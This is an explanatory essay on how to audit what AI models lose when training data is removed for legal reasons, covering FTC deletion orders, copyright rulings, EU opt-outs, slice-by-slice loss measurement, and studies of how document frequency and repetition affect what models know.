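# Auditing what AI models lose when training data has to be removed

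## Why training data gets removed and what counts as a regression

Developers train AI models on large collections of text, images or recordings, and they can lose the right to use part of a collection after the model is in use. A regulator may order a company to destroy what it made from personal photographs. A developer may lose a copyright case, a licence may run out, or a website's owner may forbid crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk). To keep offering a comparable product, the developer then has to train a replacement without the material, and the replacement may be worse at some things.

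An audit compares the old model, which the developer trained with the disputed material included, with the retrained model, which the developer trained from scratch without it. The removed set is the documents, images or recordings left out of the retraining. A regression is any task or behaviour on which the retrained model does worse than the old model.

### How documents end up in the weights

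A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights and a fixed recipe for using them to turn text into predictions. Developers cut their text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words. In pretraining, they run the model over this text, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Wherever the token that came next got a low probability, the training program adjusts the weights to raise it. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, cites a reported figure of 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

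After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. It learns to do these things mostly in post-training, when developers adjust the same weights further using example answers and scores for the model's own attempts. A developer who retrains the model has to repeat both stages, so its refusals can change even if the developer removed only pretraining documents.

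The arithmetic of training explains why deleting a file leaves its effect in place. In the simplest version of the procedure, write w(t) for the weights before step t and x(t) for the piece of text that the program uses at that step. Then

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(x(t), w(t))

where g is the direction in which the prediction error on that text rises fastest and η is a small step size. The finished weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all these steps. Once training is over, running the model takes the weights and nothing else, so wiping the file from a disk changes no answer. Nor can an engineer simply subtract the step that the file caused. Each step depends on the weights at that moment, and the file had already shifted the weights for every step that followed. Without document number 500, step 501 would have come out slightly differently, and so would all the steps after it. Training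 again without the document is the only sure way to get weights that owe nothing to it.

The legal scholar Wilf-Townsend borrows law professor Tiffany Li's phrase "algorithmic shadow" for what stays in a model after its training data is removed. Wilf-Townsend notes that Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT. A model can also draw inferences about people from data that it never repeats.

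### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first ordered a company to delete its models in 2019. Cambridge Analytica had harvested personal data from Facebook users and used it to train ad-targeting algorithms. The FTC required the company to destroy the data and any algorithms that came from it "in whole or in part".

Everalbum followed in 2021. The company ran a photo-storage app and trained face recognition on its users' pictures. The FTC said it misled them about whether they could opt out of that training and whether it deleted their photos when they deactivated their accounts. The final order covered the photos and every model that Everalbum had developed wholly or partly from them, although, as Wilf-Townsend notes, the company had also used public datasets. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted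 nearly identical terms in 2022 over children's data from a weight-loss app. Comparable orders came against the camera maker Ring and the education company Edmodo in 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the software company Avast in 2024, and two data brokers in January 2025. Ring's order made an exception where deletion was "technically infeasible". Rite Aid also had to tell third parties that had received its customers' images to delete the models they had trained on them.

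The agency has not always required companies to delete their models. In 2023 it charged Amazon with unlawfully keeping Alexa recordings of children's voices and using them to improve speech recognition. The order did not require Amazon to delete its existing models, but it barred the company from using recordings to create or improve models once the law required those recordings to be deleted. An order like this leaves the current product unchanged, so any loss would appear in the next version.

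The deletion orders all require destruction but not retraining, so the company decides whether to build a replacement. Nearly all of them are settlements, and Wilf-Townsend (2025) found that nobody had yet challenged the FTC's authority to impose the remedy.

A more recent deletion is harder to classify because it is unclear whether a regulator prompted it. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos, with location and demographic data, to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the data. Nine days later, the company informed the office of Lori Trahan, a member of the US Congress, that any models it had built from the photos were gone too. A week before the certification, the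 FTC had announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, but it did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. On the blog Inside Privacy, the privacy lawyers Lindsey Tonsager and colleagues describe settlement terms that forbid OkCupid to misrepresent how it handles personal data but include no duty to delete a model, so the settlement itself probably did not compel the deletion. Still, companies do not usually certify things to a regulator unprompted, and Clarifai's communications with the agency are not public.

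### Copyright cases in the United States

As written, copyright law goes further than consumer protection law. A US court may order the destruction of articles "by means of which" someone can reproduce infringing copies, and a model that emits its training text arguably fits that description. In its 2023 suit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles. Wilf-Townsend cites a February 2024 count in which four of sixteen copyright complaints over generative AI made such a request. The statute allows but does not require such an order. A judge first considers whether the plaintiff has suffered irreparable injury, whether money would be inadequate, how the hardships compare and where the public interest lies.

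The largest settlement so far did not require changes to any trained model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the maker of Claude for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but sent the question of the pirated copies to trial, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before the trial, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. *Same Book, Fair Use for Training*, a commentary that follows the court docket, reports that the settlement covers 482,460 works. Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi, and its copies of them, except those it has to preserve as evidence, but it does not have to delete or alter any trained model. Anthropic also stated in the agreement that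 the training sets of its commercial models contained no data from those two sources, though no court has examined the statement. If the statement is accurate, the settlement removes no training data from any model on sale. It does reduce the data Anthropic can use to train its next model, unless the company gets the same books another way.

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* reached a ruling against a developer. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that ROSS's use of 2,243 Westlaw headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points of law, was not fair use. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls it the first ruling of its kind from a US appeals court. According to the opinion by Montgomery-Reeves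 (2026), *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, contractors used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions in about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a question with passages from judgments, which the contractors graded from great to irrelevant. The appeal concerned only whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether the use was fair. Retraining was not at issue, and ROSS had shut its platform in 2021. ROSS's system did not generate new text, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately.

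One of those pending cases is *Concord v. Anthropic*. In March 2026 music publishers asked the court to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). The publishers did not ask for retraining when they requested an injunction. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue.

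### Opt-outs and injunctions in Europe

European Union law lets copyright owners restrict some copying of their works before any lawsuit. An exception in EU copyright law allows anyone with lawful access to works to copy them for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Owners can opt out of this exception for commercial uses by reserving their rights, and for material online the reservation must be machine-readable. Websites often try to do this with robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. Article 53 of the EU AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content.

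An opt-out changes what a developer may collect in the future, but does not by itself change existing model weights. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the Hamburg Court of Appeals held in December 2025 that an owner's stated opt-out is not necessarily machine-readable enough to be effective. A developer and a website's owner can therefore disagree about whether the site belongs in the removed set.

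German courts have also come closer than any others to ruling against a model itself. On 31 July 2026 the Munich District Court I largely granted the claims of GEMA, the German collecting society for composers and songwriters, against the music generator Suno. Certain versions of Suno's system could reproduce six well-known works. The court held that the presence of those works inside models on German servers was itself an infringing copy, and it granted an injunction. The judgment is open to appeal, and the court at first published only a press release on its reasons. Suno could presumably comply by buying a licence or taking the affected versions off German servers, so the injunction is not an order to retrain. The same court had earlier ruled for GEMA against OpenAI over song lyrics. That case concerns a language model, but eWEEK's *German Court Ruling Could Change AI's Tune* reports that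 the decision applies only to older versions of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's appeal is pending.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ordered a developer to retrain a large language model. Wilf-Townsend found in 2025 that no court had ruled on model deletion of any kind, and none of the later decisions described here contains a retraining order. Developers still have to remove training data because of settlements, licences, opt-outs and the wish to avoid further lawsuits.

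### Whether deleting a whole model is proportionate

Wilf-Townsend's objection to model deletion starts from the words "in whole or in part". He calls the result a "no bad bytes" rule because a single unlawful file is enough to require deleting the entire model, however little the file contributed. His example is Shakespeare's complete works, which run to 884,647 words, or about 1.18 million tokens, roughly 0.000009% of GPT-4's reported training data. The plays give some benefit to a user who wants help with an essay on *Hamlet*, but GPT-4's ability to write code or translate documents would suffer little or not at all without them. If training on the plays had been unlawful, GPT-4's owner would lose far more from deleting the model than it had gained from using them.

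He adds that FTC officials have defended deletion orders as a form of disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer hands over the profits of the wrong. Courts limit disgorgement to profits they can trace to the wrongful act, but the FTC's deletion orders don't require this tracing. That mattered little in the early cases, because a face-recognition tool made from users' photos probably owed most of its value to those photos. But if private plaintiffs seek the deletion of very large models, a modest claim could put a company's most valuable asset at risk.

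Defenders of the remedy answer that milder penalties fail. A company that deletes the data but keeps the model keeps most of what it wanted the data for, and the model can go on revealing or inferring private facts. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, while an FTC commissioner, wrote that companies should learn from the remedy that illicit collection is "Not worth it". A fine could in principle deter equally well, but someone would have to work out how large it should be, and deletion avoids that calculation. Wilf-Townsend's proposed test requires a similar calculation, of how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data. The law professor Margot Kaminski, who reviewed his article for Jotwell in 2025, doubts the test because she thinks the valuation problems could undo some of the remedy's main benefits. She also takes up the legal scholar Christina Lee's distinction between deletion because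 of where the data came from and deletion because the model is harming people. The second kind works more like a product recall, so the value of the data has little bearing on it.

Much of the disagreement over tainted data is about how much worse the model would be without it, which can be measured. Token counts are a poor guide to that loss. Shakespeare is a tiny share of GPT-4's data and probably a tiny share of its value. The 2,243 headnotes in the ROSS case were also a small body of text, but they helped teach the system the task it was built for. Wilf-Townsend allows for such cases by excluding any "distinctly valuable subset" of the data from his argument. Finding out whether a removed set is such a subset requires comparing models trained with and without it.

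### Retraining and its substitutes

People often describe several different operations as "removing" data from a model. Retraining means discarding the old weights and training again from random starting values on the remaining data. Filtering takes the same documents out before the first training run, so the developer has no old model to compare against unless they train one for that purpose, as researchers do in experiments.

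Unlearning edits the weights of an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. It costs far less than retraining, but the edited weights are still derived from the original ones. An order that covers models developed "in whole or in part" from the data would, read literally, cover the edited model too. Output blocking leaves the weights unchanged and filters what the model produces, for example to stop a song lyric from reaching the user. That may be enough where the complaint is about outputs, but it does not address the Munich court's finding that the copy is inside the model.

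An output filter may stop a model from quoting a novel without making its answers about the plot any worse. This doesn't show how well a model trained without the novel would answer the same questions.

### Measuring the loss slice by slice

A slice is a group of test items that share a property, such as medical questions or questions in Portuguese. For each slice s, the quantity under audit is

loss(s) = old score(s) − retrained score(s)

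with both models taking the same test under the same conditions. A positive loss is a regression and a negative one is an improvement. The score can be the percentage of correct answers or the percentage of dangerous requests that the model refuses, as long as higher means better; for an error rate, the auditor flips the sign. The average loss over a whole test is the sum of the slice losses, each multiplied by that slice's share of the items.

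An average score can hide changes in individual slices of a test, as this invented example shows. A developer has to remove a collection of medical textbooks and replaces them with more code and general web text. The test has four slices of equal size, scored by percent correct.

| Slice | Old model | Retrained model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 82 | −2 |
| Programming | 70 | 73 | −3 |
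| Mathematics | 75 | 78 | −3 |
| Medical questions | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Average | 71.25 | 71 | 0.25 |

The average loss is only a quarter of a point because small gains elsewhere mostly offset the damage in medicine, where the retrained model gets nine more questions in every hundred wrong. A simple measure of unevenness is the worst slice's loss minus the average loss, here 9 − 0.25 = 8.75 points. If every slice had dropped by five points, the average loss would be 5 points and the unevenness zero. That model would be worse overall, but it would have no weak spot hidden by the average.

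An average can hide a loss even when no other scores improve. If medical questions made up 2% of the test and nothing else changed, the same nine-point drop would lower the average by 0.18 points. An auditor who groups medicine under a broad "science" heading may also miss the drop. But if the test is divided into hundreds of small slices, some will show large losses by chance, and the auditor will need statistical tests to tell those from real ones. An auditor does better to choose the slices before looking at any scores, and to base some of them on the removed data's subjects, its languages, and the kinds of question its documents used to answer.

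## Why the losses are uneven: redundancy, rarity and repetition

How much worse a retrained model answers a question depends mostly on how many documents that help answer it remain in the training data. Dropping a newspaper's archive removes one of thousands of accounts of a presidential election, but perhaps the only account of a village court case. It also leaves the developer with less text, so they must either repeat what remains during training or add text from elsewhere. That choice can affect skills that have little to do with newspapers.

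### How accuracy rises with the number of documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence for where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and over 55% when about 10,000 did, a gain of roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase. The counts are rough, because when the researchers checked 300 of the matched documents by hand, a third held enough to answer the question and another 27% held something relevant. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions weren't simply harder.

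The same team then tested whether having more relevant documents causes higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web pages. They then sampled 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The deletion removed about 30% of C4. The two models scored about the same on questions with few relevant documents, since the first model already got most of them wrong, but the second did much worse on questions with many. Its training was also 30% shorter, so the missing documents may not explain the whole gap.

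That experiment deleted all the documents about a fact, whereas a publisher's withdrawal usually leaves some. If accuracy rises by b points for each tenfold increase in documents, a partial removal costs

loss = b · log₁₀(documents before / documents after)

The slope b is set to 15 here only for illustration. If a fact appears in 1,000 documents and 8% of them are removed, the predicted loss is 15 · log₁₀(1,000/920), or about 0.5 points. If a fact appears in 12 documents and 10 are removed, the predicted loss is 15 · log₁₀(12/2), or about 12 points. The rare fact's predicted loss is over twenty times as large, even though the common fact loses eight times as many documents. With BLOOM's slope of about 10, both losses would be a third smaller. These are averages over many facts with the same counts, since the model gets any single question right or wrong. The formula fails when no documents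 remain, because it gives an infinite loss and the real loss can't exceed the old model's score.

Later work supports the logarithmic shape. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a controlled test with 2,048 invented facts, such as the product line of a nonexistent company. Because the facts were invented, no other training text could have supplied them. Models that never saw the facts scored around chance on questions about them, and accuracy rose roughly logarithmically as the researchers added documents stating them. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a positive correlation between log frequency and accuracy in every model it examined with public training data. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of a paper's citation count explained 56% of the variation in how faithfully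 a model reproduced the paper's bibliographic details, though the curve flattened among the most cited papers.

A straight line cannot continue for ever, because accuracy stops at 100%. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked about 8,900 answers against bibliographic databases. Their formula is

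quality = σ(α · log₁₀P + β · log₁₀S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ is a function that climbs from 0 to 1 in an S shape, and the other letters are fitted constants. Across the 16 models in the main analysis, P and S explained 60% of the variation in quality. S is a stand-in for how much the models read about a topic, which the researchers could not count directly.

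The slope of this curve at quality q is proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a topic at 50% and 0.09 for one at 10% or 90%. The same proportional cut in documents should therefore reduce quality nearly three times as much for the topic at 50%. A test made up of very easy and very hard questions could miss most of a regression.

Some experiments show a threshold instead of a smooth curve. For *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% or less of the training text, but about 80% of their details when they made up 40%. Longer training did not help a smaller model when the share was 20%, even after about 3,000 exposures to each biography. The researchers attribute the threshold to a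 model's limited capacity, which training uses wherever it reduces prediction error most. Below a certain share, learning the biographies reduces the error less than using the same capacity for the web text. The threshold is lower for larger models.

The effect seems to depend on how often each fact appears. If the removed set repeated facts found in other documents, removing it could push those facts below the threshold, and the model could lose nearly all of them. If it held facts that the other documents lack, the developer could show the model the remaining documents more often, and the model might learn their facts better than before. Gu's team got such a gain by discarding a random part of the biographies. Specialist collections make up a far smaller share of real training sets than these biographies did, so it is unknown how often a legal removal would cross a threshold.

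### When other documents state the same fact

The document counts cover the whole training set, so a fact can survive the removal of its original source. In the formula, only the share of a fact's documents that disappears affects the loss:

| Share of a fact's documents removed | Loss at the illustrative slope of 15 |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 4.5 points |
| 90% | 15 points |
| 99% | 30 points |

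Even when a large newspaper breaks a story, its own pages may be a small share of the documents about it, because other sites often republish or summarise news. By contrast, the only trade journal that covers marine insurance pricing could hold 90% of the documents on that subject. An auditor should also check who owns the other copies, because they will be removed too if the same company owns them or their owners also opt out. A dispute over a novel would probably remove pirated copies along with the official one, but reviews and plot summaries could usually stay.

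Replacement text is of limited help because facts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues compared how often five separately assembled collections covered the same trivia facts and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between them. A developer who replaces a specialist archive with another general web crawl therefore mostly gets more documents about things the model already knew.

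Counting the obvious documents can also understate redundancy. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) searched a model's training text for documents that matched particular test questions, altered them and repeated that part of the training. They found the matched documents did not fully explain the model's abilities. Some of the knowledge presumably came from text the search missed. The retraining also began from a partly trained model, which may already have learned part of the answer.

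### Repeating the text that remains

If data is removed but the amount of training stays the same, the model repeats the remaining data more often. A model trained on D tokens from a collection of U unique tokens goes through the collection D/U times. If the full collection was just large enough for one pass, removing 10% of it raises the number of passes to 1.11, and removing 75% raises it to 4.

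Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure the cost of repeating text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a prediction error only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. From such runs they fitted a formula for how many fresh tokens the repeated text is worth:

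effective tokens = U · [1 + 15 · (1 − e^(−(passes − 1)/15))]

Here 15 is their rounded estimate of how slowly repeats lose value. Four passes count as about 3.7 times the data in a single pass, sixteen count as about 10.5 times, and no number of passes counts as more than 16 times.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that one constant does not fit every case. The text in a second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated text fell to half after four or five passes in models that trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, but only after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The extra prediction error, compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, was nearly proportional to

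z = (passes − 1) · parameters / U

Removing data raises z by increasing the number of passes and reducing U. Suppose a model makes four passes over a collection, and the developer loses half of the text but keeps the same training budget. The number of passes rises from four to eight, z grows by a factor of 14/3, and the extra error becomes about five times as large. If the model had made only one pass before the removal, it would now make two, which would add almost no error.

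So repetition should do the most harm to material that developers already repeat. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes non-English text, high-quality code, mathematical text and medical data as acutely scarce. Repetition is also worse for code than for web text. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, models trained on twelve passes over GitHub code predicted new code less well than models trained on one pass, whereas models still gained from twelve passes over web text. The harm was smaller when only part of the training mix was repeated, and in that case the formula for whole collections overstated it about fourfold. Their models had at most about two billion parameters.

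All these measurements are of prediction error on new text, which is a poor guide to lost facts. A developer who removes half of a medical collection and trains on the rest twice as many times may see little change in how well the model predicts medical prose. The model will still fail on a rare disease that was described only in the removed half, because repeating the remaining text doesn't supply the missing information.

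### Skills that depend on other kinds of text

Text of one kind can also teach a model skills that it uses on another kind, an effect researchers have studied most closely with computer code. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's ordinary text with Python code and saw no drop in its average score on 19 language tasks. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reported that a model trained partly on code did better on most reasoning tasks, including ones with no code in them. But Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) pointed out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that this model had apparently trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only ones on about 26.5 billion, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra data.

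Petty's team held the total at 132 billion tokens and varied the share of code from 0% to 90%. More code improved performance on arithmetic and tasks with formally structured output, but it could hurt performance on tasks involving grammar and real-world knowledge. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, found a similar trade-off in models with 470 million parameters. Reasoning scores were best with 25% code, 3.4% higher than with none. World knowledge scores were 3.4% lower with 25% code than with none, and 31% lower with 75%. Going by these figures, a developer that loses all its code and replaces it with prose should get a model that reasons slightly worse but knows slightly more facts.

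Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, got a different result for mathematics. They removed standalone programs from a ten-trillion-token collection and enlarged everything else in proportion. Programming scores fell sharply, but mathematics scores rose. The model that kept the programs scored 14% lower on mathematics on average and 47% lower on olympiad problems, with almost no difference on simple word problems.

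Much of the conflict may come from what each team counted as code. Zhao's team kept notebooks, question-and-answer pages and other documents that mix code with explanation, and thinks these documents account for many of the reasoning gains that earlier work credited to code. Aryabumi's team included web markup and similar material in its code. If Zhao's team is right, losing a site where programmers explain their answers could damage a model's reasoning more than losing a larger archive of programs without explanations.

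Mathematical text also affects performance outside mathematics. In the same experiments, a model trained with it scored 37% higher than one trained without it on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, but 17% lower on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about code. For *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), researchers trained small models with one dataset left out at a time. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, hurt performance on code, mathematics and general knowledge more than leaving out any other dataset. Wikipedia contributed little to mathematics or code but was important for facts. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), models trained on a larger share of code scored lower on physical common sense and higher on some social reasoning tests, though the comparison covered only three shares of code.

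Skills can depend on frequency as well. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) found that models did much better on numerical problems whose terms often occurred together in the training text. Removing data could therefore make a model worse at a calculation in an unfamiliar setting without affecting the same calculation elsewhere.

### Predictions for a legal removal

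Average losses on broad tests should be small. Most questions in Kandpal and colleagues' trivia set were about facts that appear in 100 to 100,000 documents in the collections they examined. If a removal takes 10% of the documents about each fact, the illustrative slope gives a loss of 0.7 points, and the extra repetition adds very little.

Losses should be much larger where a few publishers hold most of the writing on a subject. At the same slope, removing 80% of the documents that contain a fact lowers accuracy on it by about 10 points. The largest losses within such a subject should be on questions that the old model answered correctly about half the time.

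Small languages should lose more than English because several of these effects coincide. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that filtering a well-known web collection realistically leaves 100 million tokens of text for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. One newspaper or broadcaster can supply much of that text, and a developer who wants a usable model probably already repeats it many times. If knowledge does not pass reliably between languages, as the title of *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests, English documents can't fully make up for the loss.

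Effects on skills less closely related to the removed data are harder to predict. Removing textbooks or worked answers will probably hurt reasoning. Removing code without explanations should hurt programming and may even improve mathematics, depending on what the developer replaces it with. The overall account would be in doubt if a small removal lowered average scores across many subjects by several points, or if specialist subjects lost no more than general ones.

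### Model size, post-training and search

Developers rarely retrain a model at exactly its old size, and a larger size can hide the effect of losing data. On trivia facts with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters. Smith and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters raised the quality of references by about 22 points within the Llama family of models, whereas ten times as many works on a topic was associated with a rise of about 8 points across families. These figures imply that doubling a model's size would make up for losing 86% of the works on a topic, which is too generous because no model can recall a paper that its training text never mentions. Still, an auditor should not take a larger retrained model's good score as evidence that removing the data did no harm.

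The formulas leave out post-training. Most of the experiments tested models right after pretraining, but a developer could later restore some of a model's lost knowledge of a subject by training it on new example answers. Accuracy scores also count a refusal and a wrong answer the same way, even though a model that lacks a rare fact often makes up an answer.

Search can also make up for missing knowledge. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose most on the rarest facts. A product that uses search may therefore show little of the underlying model's loss, as long as its developer is still allowed to search the removed material or can find the same facts elsewhere.

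Even with model size and training held fixed, document counts predict the average result for a slice of facts better than they predict whether the model knows a particular fact. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model at regular intervals during its training. Between tests, the model learned 8% of the facts that had appeared ten times or fewer and forgot roughly 5% of those that had appeared more than a thousand times.

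## Experiments that remove websites which opted out of crawling

If document counts are a good guide, removing a few per cent of the documents on every subject should barely lower a model's average scores. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested this on websites that had opted out of AI crawling. They trained small models with and without data from those sites and called the difference in test scores the data compliance gap. For general knowledge, they found a gap "close to 0%". However, some of their tests could hardly have detected a loss, and many more websites have opted out since.

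### How the researchers built the two collections

Fan and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages drawn from the public web archive Common Crawl. Common Crawl's crawler obeys a site's robots.txt file as it stands on the day of the visit, so a newspaper that began blocking crawlers in 2023 still has its 2019 articles in the archive. The team looked up the robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025. If a site barred any of 11 named AI crawlers, or all crawlers, they deleted its pages from every year.

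The filtering removed 8% of the tokens. News, science and health sites lost the most pages, among them the BBC, the *New York Times*, WebMD, BioMed Central and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The mix of subjects hardly changed, with news articles and science pages making up a slightly smaller share of the filtered collection and personal blogs a slightly larger one.

The unfiltered collection also lacks anything that publishers put online after barring Common Crawl's crawler, because Common Crawl follows robots.txt when it visits a site. The comparison therefore measures what a model loses when a developer applies new opt-outs to old pages. A developer that had ignored robots.txt all along might lose more by starting to comply.

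The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each collection. They trained both models on 100 billion tokens, about 2% of the available text, so no text had to be repeated. This separates the effect of losing particular sites from the effect of having less text.

### Scores on ten general tests

The ten tests cover school science, exam questions, everyday physical and social situations, and predicting how a passage continues. The last column shows results for a third model, whose training data also excluded news publishers that had not opted out. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

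| Test | Random guessing | All sites | Opted-out sites removed | News removed as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| MMLU | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| PIQA | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| Social IQA | 33 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
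| LAMBADA | near 0 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average | | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.8 |

Fan and colleagues report an average of 42.6 for the last column, but its ten scores average 42.75, the same as the ten scores in the previous column.

The model trained without the opted-out sites did slightly better on average, but only because it scored 5.3 points higher on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. It is hard to see why removing newspapers and medical sites would cause this gain, and much of it may be due to chance. On the other nine tests, the model without the sites averaged 41.1 and the model with them averaged 41.4. The model without them did worse on five of these tests, better on two and equally well on two.

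Some of the tests were also too hard for models of this size. CommonsenseQA has five answer options, and all three models scored about 20%, which is what guessing would give, so losing data couldn't make them worse. A somewhat larger model might not have helped. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 19% to 22% on the same test for models with up to 8 billion parameters trained on 83 billion tokens. On OpenBookQA and Winogrande, the model trained on all the sites scored only about two points above guessing.

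The short training run also hides losses on rare facts. If the 2% sample was random, a fact mentioned in 50 documents would have appeared in training about once, and a fact mentioned in ten would usually not have appeared at all. Neither model had much chance to learn such facts, so the experiment could not have revealed the large losses that document counts predict for them.

None of the ten tests covers programming, although Stack Exchange and MathWorks, which makes technical computing software, were among the 50 sites that lost the most pages. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for reliable tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning.

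In a small model, removing these sites caused little or no loss of common knowledge that thousands of other pages also contain. The scores support only this claim, which is narrower than "close to 0%" suggests.

### Facts from tables and altered claims

On Pinocchio, a test that sorts factual claims by the kind of knowledge they need, the model trained without the opted-out sites was noticeably worse on facts from tables, lists and databases. It was also worse on claims altered to mislead a language model.

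Fan and colleagues suggest that tables and lists are common on scientific and biomedical pages, and that reading news articles helps a model resist false claims. Both ideas are plausible, but the comparison can't confirm either because the team removed all the sites together. The differences on Pinocchio were smaller in later runs on 1.7 trillion tokens, where the team restored some of the removed sites near the end of training.

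### Why removing the news cost so little

For the third model, the researchers removed a list of 1,158 news publishers from the filtered collection, whether or not the publishers blocked crawlers. This took out about another 4% of the tokens. The average score on the ten tests stayed the same, and scores did not fall on Pinocchio's questions about recent changes to Wikipedia articles or about political claims, where news should have helped most.

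Republication is probably a large part of the reason. The team searched both collections for documents that shared a run of 50 consecutive words with pages from three of the removed sites. The last column below is a rough estimate that assumes the number of documents fell by 8%, as the number of tokens did.

| Site | Documents with a match, before | Documents with a match, after | Matching documents that remained |
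|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.354% | 0.267% | about 69% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% | about 83% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% | about 59% |

The researchers read some of the remaining matches and found that many of those for the *Times* were republished articles. A personal blog, for example, had copied a report about a quantum computing laboratory that Google was setting up. Medical Xpress itself reprints university press releases and agency stories, so other sites often carry the same text. A search for exact wording misses pages that report the same events in different words, so these figures will understate how many of the facts survived.

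The matches for Stack Exchange, by contrast, mostly come from passages that its users quoted from elsewhere, such as a verse of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The users' own answers are rarely republished, so removing the site removed most of them from the training data. If Zhao and colleagues are right about such pages, losing them could weaken a model's reasoning, and the ten tests would hardly have shown it.

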